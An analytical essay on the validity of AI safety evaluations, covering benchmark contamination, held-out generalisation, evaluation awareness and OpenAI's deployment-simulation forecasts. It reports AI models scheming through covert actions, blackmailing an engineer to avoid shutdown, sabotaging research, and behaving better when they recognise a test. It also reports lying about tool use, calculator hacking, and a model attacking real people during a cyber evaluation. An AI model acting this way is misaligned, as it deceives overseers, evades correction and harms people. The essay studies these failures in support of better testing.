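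The result also depends on the comparison model. With Trinity in place of Nemotron, the remainder is 31.6 points. Another table in the preprint gives Trinity's success rate on new prompts as 56.7% rather than 88.1%, which would make the remainder 63.1 points. The samples are also small, so even if both assumptions hold, the 49.7 points have a 95% margin of error of about 23 points.

A program counted a response as compliance unless it contained a typical refusal phrase. Its verdicts agreed with those of a language-model judge only slightly more often than expected by chance. Wedd argues that this bias cancels out because the same program scored both sets. That holds only if the program makes the same errors on both, and models may well refuse a scenario about a machine in different words from a one-line request. The program also counted empty responses as compliance. Qwen3.5, a larger model,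 returned empty responses to 11 of 28 new prompts, and counting these as refusals reduced its attack success rate from 46.4% to 7.1%.

Even if all these problems were solved and a large difference remained, it would not prove that Qwen had trained on AdvBench. Its developer could have taught it to refuse thousands of other blunt, one-line requests, which would lower the attack success rate on AdvBench but have little effect on the rate for the machine scenarios. Wedd concedes that a fully controlled experiment would need new prompts in the same direct format as AdvBench.

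### A detector tested on a different task

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop in *GuardNet*. ProtectAI-v2, one of several detectors of prompt injections and jailbreaks that they compared with their own, had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had generated for the team, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They take this as evidence of memorisation, and of a complete failure on attacks published after ProtectAI-v2's release.

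The two sets are an odd basis for that conclusion. The detector did perfectly on the 50 unpublished prompts and failed on JailbreakBench, which is public. The team acknowledges, however, that the language model may have reproduced well-known attacks in the unpublished prompts.

A simpler explanation is that JailbreakBench tests for something the detector was not built to find. Its 200 prompts are 100 openly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and none contain injected instructions. Protect AI describes its detector as a tool for finding prompt injections and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector, and it flagged none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. In the same tests, it flagged 74% of the jailbreaks and all the attempts to extract a password.

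AdvBench came out in 2023, the year before the detector, so the newness of its requests does not explain why the detector failed on them. JailbreakBench includes some of the same requests. A detector that does not flag plain harmful requests would score zero there whether or not it had memorised anything else.

The study also describes the JailbreakBench prompts as unseen by every classifier it tested. That claim is doubtful for two of the language models in the comparison, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, because they came out after JailbreakBench was published.

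### Can publishing a prompt make models less safe?

Contamination could also make a model behave worse on a public test, rather than better. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a study by aithos, used a well-known 2023 test in which a model acting as a trader can use inside information. The researchers wrote 200 variants of the prompt, some much shorter or longer than the original, and ran each 100 times on eight models. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, and almost never with the much shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, and rarely with much shorter or much longer ones.

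The study suggests that training on the published prompt may have created these weak spots. This is possible, since a model could have read accounts of GPT-4 choosing to trade illegally in the same scenario. But some models whose training data predates the prompt also did worse on it and on variants of similar length. Qwen 3 did about as badly on reworded versions of similar length as on the original, which suggests that length or amount of detail matters more than exact wording. The study gives good reason to test several versions of a prompt, but little evidence about the effect of contamination.

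### What would a matched twin set show?

The missing comparison uses new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones. The table shows the attack success rate each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Public prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New prompts of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the public prompts themselves | Low | High | High |
| The model refuses this kind of prompt but not others | Low | Low | High |

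The two explanations differ only in the middle column, and neither Young nor Wedd has results for it.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school-level math problems. They matched it to GSM8k, a popular public benchmark, on features such as how often people solved the problems and how many steps the solutions took. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had overfitted to the public ones. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

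A safety version could compare AdvBench with a new list of one-sentence requests that has the same mix of harms. Reviewers who don't know which list a request came from could check that the two lists are equally harmful and direct. Researchers could also run both lists on models trained before AdvBench appeared. Those models cannot have seen either list, so any difference between their results would come from the prompts. Researchers would need about 250 prompts in each list to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success rate from 15% to 25%.

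*JailbreakBench* allows a rough check of whether models have learned to refuse public prompts, though it wasn't designed for this. Its 55 original requests are in the same format as 45 older ones from two sources, and the paper reports attack success rates separately for each group. It tested four attack methods on four models, and attacks succeeded at least some of the time in 12 of the 16 combinations. If the models had learned to refuse the older requests, attacks should have worked better with the new ones. In eight of the 12 combinations, the success rate was lower for the new requests than for either older group, and in the other four it fell between the rates for the two older groups.

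This is weak evidence about today's models. The four models date from 2023 or earlier, so their developers had little or no time to train them on AdvBench, and only 18 of the requests come from it. The three groups also cover different mixes of harms, which the paper gives as the likely reason for the lower rates. Rerunning the comparison on current models would not help much, because all 100 requests have been public since 2024.

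As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a matched twin of AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench with results for current models. The most suitable existing design is *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It has a practice set and a confidential official set of 12,000 prompts each, both drawn at random from the same pool. A random split suits this purpose because the two sets should differ only in who has seen them. If a model gives unsafe responses to about 5% of prompts, the difference in that rate between the two sets would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points.

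A higher rate on the official set than on the practice set would show that the model had overfitted to the practice set, through contamination or deliberate tuning. *AILuminate* also has reserve prompts that MLCommons can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting. Only 10% of the practice prompts are freely available and the rest are supplied on request, so the comparison is most informative about developers who have used the full set. Outside organisations are starting to use confidential sets like this in their testing, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with MLCommons and others on one of its Gemini models.

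*SSP-Bench* (2026) checks whether newly generated safety prompts rank models similarly to public tests. The correlation was about zero for one public test and 0.68 for another. A low correlation could mean that some models are contaminated or that the tests cover different harms. A high correlation would not rule out contamination, because the ranking would stay the same if contamination lowered every model's attack success rate on the public prompts by 20 points.

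Public prompts are still useful for finding failures. If a model complies with a harmful request that has been online for years, that is a real failure, and contamination usually makes such failures less likely. Outsiders can also repeat the test, which they cannot do with confidential prompts. A low attack success rate on public prompts is much harder to interpret. A developer who reports one should say when the prompts were published and whether safety training included them or datasets derived from them.

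## Does safety training carry over to situations held out of it?

A test scenario can be absent from the training data and still closely resemble it. Suppose a developer finds that its coding agent sometimes claims that software tests passed when they failed. The developer generates thousands of scenarios with a failing test and trains the agent to report the failure. On 500 new scenarios from the same generator, the agent falsely reports a pass in 1% of cases, down from 20% before training. The training and test scenarios are a random split of one source, so the 1% estimates Err(P), the error on cases like those in training. The developer still doesn't know whether the agent would report deleting a customer's file.

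### How different is the test from the training?

The table continues the example with tests that differ from the training in wording, setting or kind of misbehaviour.

| What is new in the test | Example | What a low rate would support |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A failing software test, with new names and file formats | The agent has not just memorised the training scenarios |
| Setting | An accounting agent finds that its totals do not match | The agent admits failures in other kinds of work |
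| Kind of misbehaviour | An agent could finish sooner by using a colleague's password | The training affected more than honesty about failures |

Which situations to hold out depends on the claim being tested. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents develop fixes for known failures, and the paper tests those fixes in new scenarios where the failure has the same cause. The held-out tests use text-based games that the agents did not work on for power-seeking, another dataset for made-up facts, and a different task format for prompt injection. The paper avoids testing for failures with other causes, because a fix for one cause may not work on another. This is sensible for judging a single fix, but it would not support a claim that a model behaves well in general.

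Developers can also measure how distinct the test prompts are from the training prompts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a classifier to tell them apart. Its AUC was 0.964 to 0.998 on three public benchmarks, compared with 0.503 when both groups came from the training data. The benchmarks clearly come from a different source, but a classifier might detect that from formatting alone, so the AUC does not show that the harms are new. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, appeared in both sets, making up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. The rate of harmful responses in that category fell from 24.2% to 3.8%, which suggests that training can reduce a harm with only a few examples of it, but not that it can do so with none.

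Safety training can carry over to new tasks and wordings. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) uses tasks in which a model can profit by exceeding its permissions. Training on the tasks alone increased both useful work and profitable violations. Safety training reduced violations on 24 new tasks, including when the researchers reworded the permission or replaced one overall limit with a limit for each account. The models also made use of a higher limit when the researchers allowed it, so the training had not simply made them overly cautious.

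Safety training seems to need more variety to carry over to new types of attack. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) trained models to resist jailbreaks of AdvBench requests, then tested them on different requests. Training against one type of jailbreak helped little against other types. Training against a mixture raised one model's safety scores on three types of attack from 0.20–0.25 to 0.87–0.99. But a broad mixture leaves fewer new types to test on, so reports should list the types that were held out of training.

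Models trained on the same examples can also generalize differently. In a toy experiment, Anthropic first trained models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences by different values. It then trained all the models on identical examples of those preferences. The models showed different preferences about literature, transport and art. A test limited to cheese could easily have missed these differences.

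### OpenAI's training against scheming

Held-out scenarios are especially important when testing for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Training against scheming could remove it or teach the model to hide it better, and either would lower the measured rate. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study of this problem conducted with Apollo Research.

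The researchers measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of written principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They also require the model to report violations, refuse openly if it cannot comply, and make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from principles would apply them in situations its training had not covered.

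For the test, different researchers built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, using different methods and aiming at different uses. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The test was far more demanding than a random split, but it was not fully external, because Apollo both led the evaluations and built training environments, and the two teams shared their training and test datasets.

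OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained. An average over 26 evaluations can hide a high failure rate in one of them. If all of o3's remaining covert actions had occurred in one evaluation, and each evaluation counted equally, that evaluation's rate would be 26 × 0.4%, or 10.4%. Developers should therefore publish the rate for each evaluation as well as the average.

The training helped less in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's internal test uses realistic prompts that might lead a model to deceive, for example by claiming to have improved a user's code when it has not. Deception on this test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of 2.2. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable because the methods differ, and it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models recognised the held-out environments as tests.

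### Training close to the test and far from it

Anthropic compared the two approaches directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and tested them on three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's pre-training ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so contamination cannot explain the results. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.

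| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Models trained on the last two datasets did equally well on this test. But on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on the advice data had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues could not have told from the three dilemmas alone which method had the wider effect.

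Released models show a similar pattern. Among them, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 has a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model. These models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The team compared many versions of the training data by their scores on the three dilemmas, so the dilemmas partly served as tuning data. The 1% result for the advice data is therefore probably a little too favourable. The broader assessment is better evidence, although the team used an older version of it.

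Training on material even less like the test also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers still consider it sensible to train on scenarios like those in the test for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. They warn that when a failure reflects a broader problem, such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

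### When a model recognises the test

A model can recognise a scenario as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, even when the scenario is unlike anything in its safety training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, even when the developer builds them from real conversations.

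Recent rates are high:

- In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a model acting as judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The rate was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, as quoted by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.
- Six OpenAI models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in a safety test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).
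- Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months, as Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June.

The first two figures measure different things, so they cannot be compared. As cheema points out, the 43% also does not show whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

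In their 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo tested how models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they added such remarks. They found that awareness rose after the anti-scheming training, as it did after ordinary training to improve a model's abilities. OpenAI therefore accepts that awareness could explain some of the thirty-fold reduction in covert actions.

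A simple calculation limits how much it could explain. Write a for the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ for the rate of covert actions in those runs, and r₀ for the rate in the others. The overall rate is

R = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Since r₁ cannot be negative, r₀ is at most R / (1 − a). After training, o3's R was 0.4%. If it recognised half of the tests, its rate on the other half was at most 0.8%. If it recognised 90%, its rate on the rest was at most 4%. Awareness could explain the whole drop from 13% only if o3 recognised at least about 97% of the tests.

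The share a has to include tests that the model recognises without saying so, which are hard to count. In a later set of case studies, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but warned that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The tests that a model does not recognise may also be the ones that give it the least incentive to misbehave, in which case a low r₀ would be less reassuring.

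### Did the training generalise, or did the model learn how tests look?

A low rate of unsafe behaviour on held-out scenarios could mean that the training generalised or that the model learned what tests look like. When the model has no reason to suspect a test, the rate should stay low in the first case and be higher in the second. Both explanations can be partly true of the same model.

Anthropic's advice data supports the first explanation. In that data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model is unlikely to have learned from it what the three test dilemmas look like. In the OpenAI study, deception also fell by more than half in conversations representative of real use, so the training seems to have had some effect outside obvious tests.

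There is some evidence of the second for Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 for general use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring had unintended flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

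Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that the six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in the safety test than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its performance, and telling it the wrong purpose made its performance substantially worse. Without such hints, the models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at a purpose by mentioning that behaviour was being measured, so awareness of being tested may not explain the change on its own.

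Bad behaviour should count against a model even when the model thinks it is being tested. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation for the UK AI Security Institute. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly decides its targets are not real could do the same in actual use.

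## Do results before release predict behaviour after it?

A developer can check how well its safety tests predict behaviour after release by measuring the same behaviour again once people are using the system. A medical case from before the first popular chatbots shows what a developer can learn this way.

### A sepsis alarm in US hospitals

Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

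*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had played no part in developing it. The AUC was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alarm in eight was correct.

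The gap came partly from how Epic had defined and dated sepsis cases, as well as from the new hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

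A later study at the same hospital found that, for the same model and patients, performance depended heavily on which predictions were counted. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used its predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

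The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

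In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. All four had adjusted the model first, so the study doesn't show how it performs without local data. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still varied between sites, from 14 at one to 37 at another. With thresholds set to catch that share, 74% to 87% of alarms were false. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

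### How deployment simulation works

A safety test of a chatbot can also mislead because its prompts differ from the ones that users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to avoid this by giving a new model real conversations from its predecessor's use. The method has five steps:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
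2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team has not yet listed.
4. The team fixes its list of categories and its graders. A grader is a language model with written instructions for deciding whether a reply belongs in a category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
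5. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

Suppose a grader flags 30 of 100,000 simulated replies for inventing the output of a tool. The forecast is then 30 per 100,000. If the grader later flags 45 of 100,000 real replies, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

The conversations come from actual use, so the population being tested, P, should be close to the one that matters, Q. They also contain few signs of a test. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as tests or real use, it labelled as tests about 5% of the real conversations, about 5% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

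Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 cover harmful content and conduct towards users, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as fabricating facts. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and the team excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

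They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first, which is available for only nine categories, uses OpenAI's difficult prompts, real requests that earlier models had handled badly. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

### Predicting rises and falls

In the nine categories that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over the three launches. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

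The comparison with the difficult prompts rests on very few cases. The two methods gave different answers for five of the 13 changes. The simulation was right on all five, but three of them concern extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so these prompts predicted no change at each launch, which counted as wrong. Missing a change is a real weakness in a test, but a different one from predicting a fall when the rate rises. Excluding the three extremism changes, the simulation was right on nine of the remaining ten and the difficult prompts on seven. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9.

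A developer also can't know before a launch which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, only which ones the simulation predicts will. The published rates show 12 such predictions, and the direction was right in 10 of them. This 83% is more useful for a release decision than the 92%, though it too comes from a small sample.

### Predicting rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared predicted and actual rates over 60 combinations of category and launch. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

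A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies but produced extremist content in only about 5. Any forecast that gets this order roughly right will correlate well with the real rates. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

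Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the old rates, and it did not. They scored each forecast with

loss = −[k × log(p) + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted share of replies and k is the share the grader later flagged. The loss is smallest when p equals k. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test, where a value below 0.05 would count as evidence for the simulation). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

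| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best forecast was for lying about tools, where the rate tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

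This way of scoring gives common misbehaviour much more weight than rare misbehaviour, so a few categories largely decide the average. If the fabricated facts category were excluded, the simulation would have had a lower average loss than the old rates, so the result doesn't show that the simulation is useless. The simulation did better than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, where the old rates were still fairly accurate.

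### Where do the errors come from?

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release period as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. If "replay" is the rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations, then

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual)

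Only the prompts differ between the forecast and the replay, so the first factor measures the effect of changing prompts. The replay and the actual rate come from the same model and period, so the second factor measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two effects can cancel, making the forecast exactly right by luck, as when changed prompts double the estimate and the simulated environment halves it.

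Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of 8 to the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

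This is encouraging, because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the effect of changing prompts may have been small because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. If a new model came with a new tool, users could send requests that nobody sent to the old one.

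Rates also changed a great deal while the same model was in use. In a typical category, they varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A forecast can therefore be right for one fortnight and wrong for another. The team measured GPT-5.4's rates over a single fortnight, starting a week after release. The team now thinks using only the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

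### How blind were the forecasts?

The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April. It first looked at the actual rates the next day. It then found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines. The table gives the p-value for comparing the simulation with each baseline at each stage.

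| Forecasts | Against the old rates | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. One had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look much less predictive than they were. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they write that the 0.047 "should not be described as confirmatory".

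OpenAI accurately calls the predictions pre-registered in its announcement but does not mention that they were revised. The team filed the revised forecasts before looking at the outcomes, so it could not adjust them to fit the answers, but they could still reflect what people had learned about GPT-5.4 in the six weeks since its release. Only the first set of forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model, and that set did not clearly beat either baseline.

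### New and rare misbehaviour

The audit in step 3 looks for problems that no category covers. GPT-5.1 was the first of these models to engage in calculator hacking, and the team later ran the audit on a simulation of that launch and found the behaviour. This is a good sign, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the team found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and concludes that none occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

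OpenAI says its experiments cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it, but it would happen dozens of times in the hundreds of millions of conversations after release. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberate attacks and tests aimed at particular dangers. In September 2026, it warned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

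### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, included forecasts from the simulation. One was that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy in about 0.056% of its replies, before any other safeguards acted. OpenAI warned that some estimates had significant biases. In July, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check these forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. Step 5 works only if the developer keeps the old procedure long enough to apply it to the real replies.

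For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the simulation underestimates a rate by half for both models, the predicted percentage change will still be correct, but the error may differ between them if they use tools differently. OpenAI predicted two significant changes, a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies about mental health. Its statistical test would flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance. The system card also gives a median simulation error of 1.2, but this comes from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, so it measures only the environment, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

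Agents are harder to simulate because they can send messages or change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses.

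OpenAI has since used such simulations for newer agents. In about one of every 400 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for Sol, over more than 54,000 tasks. Both results come from simulations that used staff tasks, and outside customers may give the agents quite different work.

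### Can public conversations replace private ones?

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's recent conversations, but they can download WildChat. Its million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers received free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the replies on 19 categories and compared the rate for each category with its rate in recent private use.

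They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. If the prediction is 10 per 100,000, the actual rate is probably between 1 and 110 per 100,000. Predictions this accurate can separate common problems from rare ones, since the rates span four orders of magnitude, but they would not show that a rate had doubled. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

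The predictions were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. Larger errors are plausible for these categories because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. The factor of 37 is harder to interpret, because elsewhere they give an average error of 3.6 for the eight dishonesty categories, which include all six agent-like ones. No error factor can be below 1, so the six could average at most (8 × 3.6 − 2) / 6, or about 4.5. The 37 must come from a different kind of average, perhaps one that a few extreme ratios dominate. Even the agent-like categories come from ordinary ChatGPT use, so neither figure measures how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's behaviour.

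A model's private reasoning helps a grader decide whether the model meant to mislead, but outsiders usually cannot read it. Without that reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### How external is this evidence?

The actual rates come from conversations after release, so this is a test on later data. It is not an external test, because OpenAI supplied the models, conversations and graders, and used those graders to produce the "actual" rates.

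The graders matter most. Suppose a model fabricates a source in 40 of every 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of these cases. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 20 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect. This agreement shows that the simulation resembles real use, but it is no evidence that the grader is right. A grader built on GPT-5 could share blind spots with the later GPT-5 models it grades. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier reports, but an outside check would be laborious. People could count false alarms by reading the flagged replies. In this example, they would also have to read about 5,000 unflagged replies to find each missed case.

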